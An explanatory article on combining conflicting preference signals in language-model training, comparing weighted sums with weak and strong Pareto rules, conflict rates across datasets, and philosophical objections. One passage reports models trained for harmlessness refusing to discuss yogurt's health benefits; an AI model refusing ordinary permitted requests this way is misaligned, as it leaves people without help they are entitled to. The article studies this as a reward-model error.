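# Pareto rules for combining conflicting preference signals in AI alignment

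## Preference signals, reward models and how they come to conflict

Developers train a large language model to answer people in two broad stages. They first train it to predict the next word across a vast body of text, then adjust it on far less data to give the kind of answers people want. Much of the second stage uses comparisons. A person or a program marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like that one more probable. But a response can be better in one respect and worse in another. It might be more helpful but less safe, or more accurate but twice as long. Each respect in which developers score or compare responses is an objective, and a preference signal is whatever supplies the comparisons on that objective, such as a person's label, another model's score or a programmed check.

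Developers who use several preference signals need a rule for combining them. The usual rule multiplies each objective's score by a weight and adds the results. A Pareto rule uses no weights and ranks one response above another only when no signal ranks them in the opposite order. How useful this is in training depends on where the scores come from, how they change the model, and how often they conflict.

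### From a label to an update

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Llama model in different ways. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* prints three of the copies' responses to a user who wants a phishing website sophisticated enough to collect people's personal data. All three are refusals. Response A also offers guidance on building a site that collects data lawfully. Response B warns that phishing is a serious crime. Response C calls it cybercrime and asks whether the user wants anything else.

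Suppose a labeller judges A more helpful than B. The prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l now form a preference pair. To get from many such pairs to a score, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, write it in the standard form, with r for the score and σ for the logistic function:

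$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

When two responses have equal scores, labellers are equally likely to prefer either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding 100 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. Their unit measures how reliably labellers pick one response over the other, not how much the choice matters.

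A reward model is a network that learns r from the pairs. It is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), which maximises the probability the model assigns to the labels people gave. The model can then score responses that nobody has labelled. The helpfulness reward model that Vu and colleagues used scored A, B and C at 11.81, −5.06 and −10.50.

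Reinforcement learning turns such scores into changes in the language model: the model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the update shifts probability towards the high scorers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to one prompt and measures each against the rest. The advantage of response i is

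$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the size of the group. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, in limited steps and with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. If A, B and C made up the group, their advantages on helpfulness would be about 1.4, −0.4 and −1.0.

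Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant that limits drift from that copy. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the change in a response's log-probability used as its score. At the first step the two models are identical, so the implied chance that y_w beats y_l is 50%. Each update pushes that chance up in proportion to how far it is from 100%.

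### One pair, two verdicts

Vu and colleagues scored the same three responses for harmlessness too, with a second reward model. Higher numbers mean safer responses.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at 50/50 weights | Sum at 20/80 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: declines, offers a lawful alternative | 11.81 | 12.31 | 12.06 | 12.21 |
| B: declines, warns of the crime | −5.06 | 18.50 | 6.72 | 13.79 |
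| C: declines, offers nothing specific | −10.50 | 11.44 | 0.47 | 7.05 |

A and B are a conflicting pair because A scores higher on helpfulness and B scores higher on harmlessness. The last two columns are weighted sums, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, with the weight on helpfulness given first. A ranks first at equal weights and B ranks first at 20/80, with the change occurring at a helpfulness weight of roughly 0.27. C ranks last whatever the weights, since both A and B score higher on both objectives.

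The conflict carries over into training. With harmlessness as the reward, the GRPO advantages become about −0.6, 1.4 and −0.8, so the update now lowers A's probability instead of raising it. In DPO, the two labels on the pair A–B produce gradients that point in opposite directions but usually differ in size. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore goes slightly too far in describing the two losses as exact negatives of each other. If the weights on the two losses sum to one, the weighted gradients cancel when the model's implied chance of A beating B equals the weight on helpfulness. With equal weights, that chance is 50%, which is where training starts, so the pair initially has no effect on the model.

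The weights in a weighted sum are hard to justify. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, object that human objectives have no natural common scale, that users seldom state weights, and that it is unclear what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean. The reward models' scales make this worse. On another prompt from Vu and colleagues, a request for a senator's home address, a response that supplies a purported address scores 10.09 higher than a refusal on helpfulness and 45.38 lower on harmlessness. Equal weights therefore favour the refusal. Multiplying every helpfulness score by five leaves the helpfulness ranking unchanged, but equal weights then favour the address. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, make the same point about labels that come from weighted sums, where the reward that varies most determines the label unless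 the rewards share a scale.

A rule without weights has none of these problems. It would rank A and B above C regardless of the units used for the scores. But it would leave the senator pair unranked, even though equal weights on the original scores gave the answer most people would want. How serious this limitation is depends on how common conflicting pairs are.

### How often signals conflict

The published rates run from under 3% to about 77%, and much of the spread comes from the method of counting.

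In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) measured how often helpfulness conflicts with other objectives, using the scores in two public datasets. In HelpSteer, people rated responses to 10,459 prompts from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated responses to 63,967 prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Tsoi and Dönmez compared helpfulness with each of the other objectives, excluded pairs of responses that tied on either one, and calculated the share of remaining pairs that the two objectives ranked in opposite orders. Helpfulness and verbosity conflict on 22.6% of pairs if developers prefer longer responses, but on 77.4% if they prefer shorter ones.

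Li and colleagues also used dataset labels but counted a pair as conflicting if any two objectives disagreed. On HelpSteer, they found conflicts in 11.86% of pairs with three objectives, 15.89% with four and 17.94% with five. The last figure is lower than the 22.6% from Tsoi and Dönmez for two particular objectives. Any conflict between those two would also count as a conflict among the five, so the two studies evidently used different pairs. The dropped ties probably explain much of the difference. On BeaverTails, a set of safety-related questions, Li and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on 53.83% of pairs.

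The labels in HH-RLHF can't show how often helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, because each comparison was judged on only one of them. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected the dataset in two parts. Crowdworkers talking to a model picked the more helpful response in one part and the more harmful response in the other. Reward models can supply the missing score. Lee and colleagues sampled responses from a model they had not yet optimised for any of the objectives, scored them with two reward models at a time, and measured how often both ranked a pair of responses the same way. The helpfulness and harmlessness models agreed on 26.0% of pairs on HH-RLHF and 26.1% on BeaverTails. Random rankings would agree half the time, so these two scores systematically oppose each other.

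The table compares conflict rates, with agreement rates converted by subtracting them from 100%. The last column gives the conflict rate that independent coin flips would produce. This rate rises with the number of objectives because each one adds another chance to disagree.

| Dataset and objectives | Scores from | Conflicting pairs | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: helpfulness with correctness / coherence / complexity / verbosity (Tsoi and Dönmez) | people | 2.7 / 6.7 / 20.2 / 22.6% | 50% |
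| UltraFeedback: helpfulness with instruction-following / honesty / truthfulness (Tsoi and Dönmez) | GPT-4 | 16.4 / 18.1 / 19.2% | 50% |
| HelpSteer: any two of five (Li and colleagues) | people | 17.9% | 94% |
| BeaverTails: helpfulness, harmlessness (Li and colleagues) | dataset labels | 53.8% | 50% |
| BeaverTails: helpfulness, harmlessness (Lee and colleagues) | reward models | 73.9% | 50% |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness (Lee and colleagues) | reward models | 74.0% | 50% |
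| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, humour (Lee and colleagues) | reward models | 61.7% | 50% |
| Reddit summaries: quality, faithfulness (Lee and colleagues) | reward models | 56.4% | 50% |

PKU-SafeRLHF looks like the best dataset for measuring how often preference labels conflict, because it has separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels on the same pairs of responses. It covers 44,600 prompts, with 166,800 comparisons that Ji and colleagues collected through joint human and AI annotation. Using reward models as labellers, Vu and colleagues found conflicts in 50–60% of the pairs that their method selected from the dataset as most likely to change the model. The method tends to select conflicting pairs because the model cannot agree with both labels at once, so this figure is not a base rate across the whole dataset. The same caution applies to their figures of 29–44% for UltraFeedback and 58–80%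 for HelpSteer.

It is still fairly clear that how often preference signals conflict depends on what they measure and on the prompt. Helpfulness and correctness nearly always agree, but helpfulness and harmlessness usually conflict on prompts that invite harm, which is the combination developers most want to get right.

### Disagreement between people, and plain error

Two people can apply the same objective to the same responses and still disagree, so conflicting preferences don't always reflect a tension between objectives. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) report in *Safe RLHF* that their crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. Some of the disagreement over the overall preference was therefore probably about how to trade helpfulness against safety, but most of it remained when workers judged each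 objective separately.

Disagreement of that size could create a lot of apparent conflict. Suppose helpfulness and safety never truly conflicted, and workers erred independently, often enough to produce those agreement figures (about 19% of the time on helpfulness and 21% on safety). A helpfulness label from one such worker and a safety label from another would still conflict on about 32% of pairs. Errors this frequent could have produced the 2.7% conflict between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer only if they were correlated, as they might be when one person fills in all the scores for a response.

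Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists several sources of labelling error, including annotator fatigue over long sessions, mood, and the influence of earlier examples. Sometimes the label is reversed. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a PKU-SafeRLHF example in which a user asks how to hide a licence plate to get free petrol, and the response marked safer is the one that assists. The same paper found that GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the "chosen" responses in its PKU-SafeRLHF data unsafe. Annotators had marked the safer of two responses, and both can be unsafe, so this figure is mostly not an error rate. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the "rejected" responses were safe, because "rejected" there often means less helpful. Developers who treat "chosen" as safe or "rejected" as unsafe therefore add noise beyond the annotators' own errors.

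Reward models also introduce errors. Lee and colleagues found that models trained mainly for harmlessness on HH-RLHF refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training scored those refusals highly, while a different one penalised them. Some of the 74% for HH-RLHF may therefore be conflict between helpfulness and a faulty measure of harmlessness, but they did not estimate how much.

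Other conflicts are too small to be meaningful. Vu and colleagues show two refusals of the request for the senator's address that end with the same sentence. One scores 2.69 higher on harmlessness and 0.25 lower on helpfulness, so the two count as a conflicting pair. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a helpfulness label on a gap of 0.25 would favor the lower-scoring response 44% of the time, which would remove the conflict. A rule that lets any single objective block a ranking treats this 0.25-point gap the same as the 45-point gap between refusing and giving the address.

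## The weak and the strong Pareto rule

The weak and strong Pareto rules differ only when two responses are equal on some objective. They are named after Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist who studied changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. In language model training, objectives take the place of people.

Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, state both rules as principles of ethics. Under Weak Pareto, A is better overall than B if A is better along every dimension of value. Under Strong Pareto, A is better overall if it is better along one dimension and at least as good along all the others. "At least as good" here means better or exactly equal. With M objectives, and r_i(A) for the score of response A on objective i, the two rules become

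$$A \succ_{\text{weak}} B \iff r_i(A) > r_i(B) \text{ for every } i$$

$$A \succ_{\text{strong}} B \iff r_i(A) \ge r_i(B) \text{ for every } i \text{, and } r_i(A) > r_i(B) \text{ for at least one } i$$

The philosophical principles give only sufficient conditions for one option to be better than another. Someone who accepts Strong Pareto can still think that a large gain in safety outweighs a small loss in helpfulness, because the principle doesn't cover such cases. The training rules above use "if and only if", so they leave a pair undecided whenever neither option meets the condition for being preferred to the other.

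Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, and a labeller rates four responses on two objectives, each on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| P: states the limit, warns that some cold remedies contain the same drug | 4 | 3 |
| Q: states the limit | 4 | 2 |
| R: gives no figure, sends the user to a pharmacist | 2 | 4 |
| S: states a limit that is too high | 1 | 0 |

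Four responses make six pairs. P, Q and R each beat S on both objectives, so both rules rank all three above S. The objectives conflict on P versus R and on Q versus R, so neither rule ranks those pairs. In the remaining pair, P and Q are equally helpful but P is safer. The strong rule therefore ranks P above Q, while the weak rule leaves them unranked because P is not better on both objectives.

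The strong rule agrees with the weak rule on every pair that the weak rule ranks, because a response that is better on every objective is also better on at least one and at least as good on the rest. It is called "strong" because it commits its user to more rankings, since its condition is easier to meet.

One can accept the weak rule and reject the strong one. Heitzig, in *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences*, describes a jury that has to give an award to one of two candidates. Every juror but one considers the candidates equally good. The strong rule gives the award to whichever candidate the remaining juror prefers, but Heitzig thinks it would be wiser to choose at random. His objection depends on treating a juror's "equal" as a vote for accepting both candidates or neither. This reading is reasonable for a juror but less so for a program that checks whether a response is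 in the right format. If two responses pass the check, their tie is no reason to ignore the other objectives.

For numerical scores, the strong rule ranks A above B exactly when every weighted sum with positive weights does. If A dominates B, each term in A's sum is at least as large as the matching term in B's, and at least one is larger. If B is better on some objective, a large enough weight on that objective puts B ahead. The weak rule is stricter because it requires A to have the higher sum even when some, but not all, of the weights are zero. P and Q fail this test because they tie when harmlessness has zero weight. Developers therefore don't need to agree about weights to agree on the comparisons that a Pareto rule makes.

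### "Weak", "weakly" and "strict"

The terminology is inconsistent. In social choice, the theory of how groups combine their members' preferences, "weak Pareto" means the weak rule. In optimisation, "weakly dominates" usually means something else. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a solution that is at least as good as another on every objective, even if it is better on none. Every response therefore weakly dominates an exact copy of itself, although neither Pareto rule would rank the copy below the original.

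Even within optimisation, usage varies. Among the papers in the table, *A practical guide to optimizing industrial thermal spraying through comparative multi-objective optimization* concerns industrial coatings, *Enabling target-aware molecule generation to follow multi objectives with Pareto MCTS* concerns molecule design, and *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the strong rule to language model responses.

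| Term | What it requires of A compared with B | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | better on every objective | Hedden and Muñoz |
| Strict Pareto dominance | better on every objective | Xu and colleagues |
| Strict Pareto dominance | at least as good on all, better on one or more | Allmendinger and colleagues |
| Weakly dominates | at least as good on all, better on one or more | *A practical guide to optimizing industrial thermal spraying through comparative multi-objective optimization* |
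| Weakly dominates | at least as good on all | Allmendinger and colleagues |
| Dominates | at least as good on all | *Enabling target-aware molecule generation to follow multi objectives with Pareto MCTS* |

"Strict Pareto dominance" can thus mean either rule. The only safe way to tell which is meant is to check how the definition treats a tie.

"Weakly Pareto-optimal" describes a response relative to a whole set, not just to one other response. A response is Pareto-optimal if no other response in the set dominates it, and weakly Pareto-optimal if no other response is better on every objective. In the painkiller example, P and R are Pareto-optimal. Q is only weakly Pareto-optimal, because P dominates it but is no more helpful. S is neither. The weak rule eliminates fewer responses than the strong rule.

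*Multi-Criteria Inverse Robustness in Radiotherapy Planning Using Semidefinite Programming* adds a third kind, "strictly Pareto-optimal", for a solution when no other solution is at least as good on every objective. P is strictly Pareto-optimal in the example. If the labeller gave a fifth response the same two ratings as P, both would be Pareto-optimal, but neither would be strictly Pareto-optimal.

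The difference between the sets can affect which response a developer gets. A weighted sum with zero weight on harmlessness scores P and Q equally, so a program that maximises it might return Q, even though P is just as helpful and safer. Positive weights on both objectives prevent this. A Pareto-optimal response can still be unhelpful. R doesn't answer the user's question, but it is Pareto-optimal because no other response is as safe.

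### Why neither rule produces cycles

Neither Pareto rule can produce a cycle, in which A ranks above B, B above C and C above A, if the comparisons on each objective meet three conditions. "Better" must be transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. "At least as good" must be transitive in the same way. And if A is better than B on an objective, B can't also be at least as good as A on it. Numerical scores always meet these conditions, because "greater than" and "greater than or equal to" do.

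For the weak rule, suppose such a cycle existed and consider any one objective, such as helpfulness. A is more helpful than B, and B is more helpful than C, so A is more helpful than C. But the last comparison in the cycle requires C to be more helpful than A, which is a contradiction, so there is no cycle. The same reasoning rules out longer cycles.

The strong rule needs a slightly different argument, because the objective on which one response wins may change from pair to pair. Suppose again that A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. Then A is better than B on at least one objective, say helpfulness. Since B dominates C and C dominates A, B is at least as helpful as C, and C is at least as helpful as A. By transitivity, B is at least as helpful as A, which contradicts A being more helpful than B. The same argument rules out longer cycles.

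The proof for the weak rule uses just one objective. If the comparisons on helpfulness contain no cycles, the weak rule has none either, even if the comparisons on other objectives do. The strong rule can still have a cycle in that case. Suppose three responses are equally helpful, but a labeller comparing them two at a time judges A safer than B, B safer than C and C safer than A. The strong rule reproduces the labeller's cycle. Such cycles can occur in raw pairwise labels, but not when a reward model scores each response separately.

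Heitzig points out that, for a group of people, a rule that rejects y whenever everyone prefers x to y works only if at least one person's preferences are minimally rational. To allow for cyclic preferences, he lets the group keep y if a chain of unanimous preferences leads from y back to x.

The proofs also assume that "at least as good" means better or exactly equal. Counting small differences as ties (margin ties) can break transitivity. Treating two responses as tied because neither is better, as happens under parity, can also break it. Hedden and Muñoz show that a rule of this sort, which they call Super-Strong Pareto, produces cycles.

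If dominance has no cycles, every finite set of responses contains at least one Pareto-optimal response. A search can find one by starting at any response and repeatedly moving to another that dominates it. The search can't return to an earlier response, since that would complete a cycle, so it must eventually reach a response that nothing dominates.

Treating undecided pairs as ties leads to a contradiction. In the painkiller example, the strong rule ranks P above Q but leaves both P–R and R–Q undecided. If "undecided" meant "equally good", P and Q would each be as good as R, and so as good as each other. Heitzig therefore distinguishes equivalence, where a person considers two options equally desirable, from undecidedness, where the person has no overall ranking, perhaps because each option is better in a different respect. A Pareto rule leaves both kinds of pair undecided, but for different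 reasons.

The pairs that a Pareto rule leaves undecided also follow no general pattern, so we can predict very little about them just from knowing that the rule was used. Heitzig cites a standard result that any partial order of n items can arise from requiring one item to be at least as good as another on every criterion, using at most n complete rankings as the criteria. A partial order is a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked and has no ties between different items.

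### How many pairs each rule ranks

How much a rule leaves undecided depends on the number of objectives, how often scores tie and how closely the objectives agree. Allmendinger and colleagues calculate the simplest case, in which the objectives are independent and ties are rare enough to ignore. A then has a 1/2 chance of beating B on each objective and a (1/2)^M chance of beating it on all M. B has the same chance of beating A on all of them. One of the two therefore dominates the other with probability

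$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^M = 2^{1-M}$$

The share of pairs that can be ranked is 50% for two objectives, 25% for three and 6.25% for five. The weak and strong rules rank the same pairs here because there are no exact ties, and the strong rule ranks additional pairs only when some scores are tied. Reward models that give scores to many decimal places come close to this case because their scores are rarely exactly equal.

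Programmed checks are often at the opposite extreme and return only yes or no. Suppose each response has an independent 50% chance of passing each check. On any one check, A alone passes with probability 1/4, B alone passes with probability 1/4, and they tie with probability 1/2. For the weak rule to rank A above B, A alone must pass every check, which has probability (1/4)^M. Doubling this to include the opposite ranking gives

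$$P_{\text{weak}} = 2\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^M$$

For the strong rule, A must do at least as well as B on every check, which has probability (3/4)^M. This includes the case in which they tie on everything, with probability (1/2)^M, so that has to come off before doubling:

$$P_{\text{strong}} = 2\left[\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^M - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^M\right]$$

For two checks, the strong rule ranks 2(9/16 − 4/16) = 10/16 of pairs, or 62.5%. For three, it ranks 2(27/64 − 8/64) = 38/64, or 59.4%. The percentages in the table are calculated from these formulas, not measured on training data. The last two columns split the pairs the strong rule leaves undecided into those where the objectives conflict and those tied on every objective.

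| Objectives | Continuous scores, either rule | Yes/no scores, weak rule | Yes/no scores, strong rule | Yes/no scores, conflicting | Yes/no scores, tied on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 3.1% | 59.4% | 28.1% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 0.2% | 41.2% | 55.7% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.0002% | 11.1% | 88.8% | 0.1% |

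With yes/no scores, the strong rule ranks more pairs on two objectives than on one, because the second objective breaks ties on the first. As developers add more objectives, conflicts outweigh this benefit. Adding objectives only reduces the number of pairs the weak rule ranks, because each one is another chance for a tie or a conflict.

As the rules rank fewer pairs, more responses become Pareto-optimal. Suppose four responses have independent continuous scores on two objectives and are ranked from best to worst on the first. The top-ranked response is always Pareto-optimal. Each later response is Pareto-optimal if it scores higher on the second objective than every response ranked above it, which has probability 1/2 for the second response, 1/3 for the third and 1/4 for the fourth. The average number of Pareto-optimal responses is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08. With five objectives,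 the average is 3.67, so the strong rule usually eliminates none of the four.

Allmendinger and colleagues found the same trend in artificial optimisation problems with ten yes/no decisions, and therefore 1,024 possible solutions. The share of solutions that were Pareto-optimal rose from less than 5% with two objectives to about half with seven and more than 99% with twenty. Developers who want a Pareto rule to choose between responses therefore have good reason to keep the list of objectives short.

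### What correlation changes

Real objectives are seldom independent. When ties are rare, positive correlation increases the share of pairs that a Pareto rule ranks and negative correlation reduces it, as Allmendinger and colleagues note. For two objectives whose scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.5 raises the share from 50% to 67%, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 33%. Under this formula, the 26.0% agreement that Lee and colleagues found between helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF corresponds to a correlation of about −0.68.

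With two objectives and no ties, the share of pairs ranked is 100% minus the conflict rate. With three, any disagreement on a pair sets one objective against the other two, which creates exactly two conflicts between objectives. The share of pairs ranked is therefore 100% minus half the sum of the three conflict rates. If any two of the objectives conflict on 20% of pairs, a Pareto rule ranks 70%. If the objectives are independent, it ranks 100% − 75% = 25%, as before.

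Yes/no scores behave differently under the strong rule. With two fair checks whose correlation is ρ, the strong rule ranks (5 + 2ρ − 3ρ²)/8 of pairs. This share rises from 62.5% at zero correlation to 66.7% at a correlation of 1/3, then falls to 50% at perfect correlation, where the second check duplicates the first and can't break any of its ties. At a correlation of −1, the strong rule ranks no pairs. The weak rule ranks (1 + ρ)²/8 of pairs, which rises steadily with correlation, from 12.5% at zero to 50% when the checks are identical.

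### The two rules in a training run

Xu and colleagues counted how many pairs each rule ranked while training a small Qwen3 model to call software tools. One reward measured how closely the model's tool calls matched the correct ones. The other rose with the length of the model's written reasoning, up to 512 words. Both rewards produce many exact ties, because two responses can make the same tool call or both reach 512 words.

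In one run, the strong rule ranked 52,421 pairs and the weak rule ranked only 6,374 of them, or about 12%. A second run gave nearly the same proportion. These counts cover only pairs in which at least one response scored above its group's average on one reward and below it on the other, so the proportion among all pairs could be different.

Xu and colleagues used the ranked pairs as extra training comparisons, then tested the model on 597 questions about tool use. It answered 64.99% correctly with the strong rule's pairs and 63.48% with the weak rule's pairs, compared with 62.48% for a method that used neither. The results are consistent with the extra pairs being useful, but the two rules differ by only nine questions. Chance could easily account for the difference between them, because the 64.99% comes from a single evaluation of one selected run.

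The larger number of pairs is also little indication of their quality. In the first run, 29,229 (56%) of the pairs that the strong rule ranked were tied on correctness. In each of these, the rule ranked the response with the longer reasoning higher, even if the two were equally wrong.

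## Is a response that wins on every signal better overall?

In the tool-calling experiment of Xu and colleagues, the strong rule often ranked one response above another only because its reasoning was longer. If the extra reasoning was worthless, the mistake could lie in the rule, the list of objectives, or the scores. Some philosophers deny the rule's assumption that an option that is better in one respect and equal in all others must be better overall.

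### Balance

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that improving one part of something can upset the balance of the whole. Hedden and Muñoz discuss her example of two lives that are identical except that one contains more pleasure. The life with more pleasure may be no better, or even worse, because the extra pleasure could unbalance it. A murder-mystery epilogue might give *Pride and Prejudice* more literary merit in one respect and still make it a worse novel. If Chang is right, Strong Pareto is false. Her argument also counts against Weak Pareto, because a huge gain in pleasure with tiny gains in everything else could upset the balance just as much.

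Hedden and Muñoz give the first life 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and the second 100 and 50, so the second dominates. They then add balance as a third dimension, equal to −2 times the gap between the other two scores. The lives now score (50, 50, 0) and (100, 50, −100), and neither dominates. Someone who adds the scores gets 100 for the first life and 50 for the second, and can agree with Chang that the second is worse without giving up Strong Pareto.

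One objection to counting balance as good in itself is that taking pleasure away from the second life would improve its balance, but doesn't seem to make the life better in any respect. Hedden and Muñoz reply that Chang can't raise this objection, because she thinks the loss could make the life better overall. Anyone else who rejects balance as a dimension has to explain how the second life can be worse overall without being worse in any respect.

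Balance could still matter in a weaker way, if each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. Hedden and Muñoz illustrate this by adding the square roots of the scores. A life at (49, 49) then gets 14 and beats a life at (100, 0), which gets 10. But (100, 50) still beats (50, 50), by about 17.1 to 14.1. On this view, extra pleasure counts for less in an unbalanced life but never makes that life worse.

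### Too much of a good quality

Chang also thinks a philosopher could have too much raw talent. This objection doesn't depend on balance, since it would apply even if talent were the only thing that mattered. Hedden and Muñoz find the example implausible. If a philosopher could also have too much originality and too much clarity, then one who was far better than a moderate colleague in every relevant way could be worse overall.

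They think the example uses the wrong dimension. If courage means willingness to take risks, more of it improves a person's character only up to a point, after which it becomes recklessness. The dimension of virtue is then closeness to the ideal amount of courage, so moving past the ideal is a loss on that dimension. In the same way, a latte gets better as its ratio of milk to coffee approaches the ideal, not as the ratio increases.

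### Improvements too small to count

Constantinescu imagines someone adding two mildly insightful lines to a David Lodge novel, and suggests that the change may be too small to make the book better. In Hsieh's similar example about grading, one article is slightly better than another in every relevant respect, but he counts them as equally good if both deserve a B. Hedden and Muñoz reply that a change large enough to make the novel more insightful should also be large enough to make it slightly better overall. Another problem with using grades is that a small improvement in the middle of a band doesn't change the grade, but one of the same size can lift an article from B to A.

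The length reward that Xu and colleagues used has bands of this kind. Their code counts the words in the model's reasoning, divides by 512, rounds to two decimal places and caps the result at 1. Reasoning of 300 or 304 words scores 0.59, while 305 words scores 0.60. If three equally correct responses have reasoning of these lengths, the strong rule ranks the one with 305 words of reasoning above the other two, which tie. The reply to Constantinescu doesn't justify this ranking, because it holds only if the small change is an improvement, and one more word of reasoning may not be one.

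Learned scores raise the same doubt, since a small gap between two responses may only reflect error in the reward model. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) addresses this problem when she asks whether a dollop of whipped cream makes a slice of pie tastier. She suggests adding more cream if the improvement is too slight to judge reliably. Developers can't enlarge the difference between two responses that a model has already written, but they can treat small gaps as margin ties.

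### What the replies cost

Hedden and Muñoz define a dimension of value as a genuine and distinct respect in which things can be good or bad, and to which overall value responds. Their defense of Strong Pareto depends mostly on the requirement that overall value responds. A quality isn't a dimension if adding more of it, with everything else equal, could fail to make a thing better. Any apparent counterexample to Strong Pareto is then evidence that someone listed the wrong dimensions. Hedden and Muñoz accept that the definition and Strong Pareto support each other.

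This is a fair defence of the principle, but it makes the principle much less useful to a developer who is still choosing objectives. To decide whether length belongs on the list, the developer must already know whether a longer response is better when all else is equal. Applying the strong rule to two responses that tie on everything except length leads to that same judgement.

Adding balance as an objective stops the rule from ranking the more pleasurable life above the balanced one, but the rule doesn't rank the balanced life higher either, so Chang's pair becomes undecided. Developers who add an objective for every way in which a response could be unbalanced will soon have a rule that ranks very few pairs. Replacing courage with closeness to the ideal amount is less likely to leave pairs undecided because the number of objectives stays the same.

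The list can also vary with context. Hedden and Muñoz suggest that if someone choosing a coat has promised a friend to ignore modest differences in price, price stops being a relevant dimension for that choice. A Pareto rule in training compares only responses to the same prompt, so developers could use different objectives for different prompts. Brevity might count when a user asks for a one-line answer but not when they ask for a full explanation.

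### Length, verbosity and complexity

A measure can be an objective if more of it is always better, all else being equal. Correctness passes this test, but length, verbosity and complexity don't. For example, you can't tell from HelpSteer's verbosity ratings whether longer or shorter responses should count as better.

Hedden and Muñoz make a similar point about how long an experience lasts. A slight pleasure and an intense pain can both last 100 hours, but the duration is good in one case and bad in the other. The length of a response is similar, since an extra paragraph helps the user if it explains something useful and does harm if it repeats a mistake.

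For n words of reasoning, the length reward of Xu and colleagues is

$$r_{\text{length}} = \min\left(\frac{n}{512},\,1\right)$$

An alternative is to score closeness to an ideal length n*, for example as −|n − n*|. The table compares the two scoring methods, using 200 words as an example of an ideal length.

| Words of reasoning | Length reward | Closeness to 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | −100 |
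| 200 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.59 | −100 |
| 512 | 1.00 | −312 |
| 600 | 1.00 | −400 |

If all five responses are equally correct, the strong rule with the length reward puts the 512-word and 600-word responses joint first. With the closeness score, it puts the 200-word response first and the 600-word response last. But the closeness score depends on choosing the right ideal length. One simple tool call might need twenty words of reasoning and a chain of several calls might need hundreds, so using the same ideal for all prompts would produce its own mistakes. Developers who don't know the right length may do better to leave length off the list of signals and accept more ties.

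In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) had already tested a length reward with the same formula and a target of 512. They chose that target because the untrained model rarely wrote more than half as much, which left room for growth, not because 512 was ideal for reasoning. They trained three small models on 4,000 tool-use examples, with and without the length reward, and tested them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark. In a third version, the target rose from 512 to 1,024 during training.

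| Model | No length reward | Fixed target | Rising target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.20% | 33.23% | 28.51% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.98% | 48.89% | 48.24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.10% | 44.98% | 43.15% |

The reward generally made the reasoning longer, especially in the Qwen models. But accuracy fell in both Qwen models, and the Llama model gained less than a point at best. Under the fixed target, the smallest model's accuracy at recognising when none of the available tools was relevant fell from 56.44% to 4.52%.

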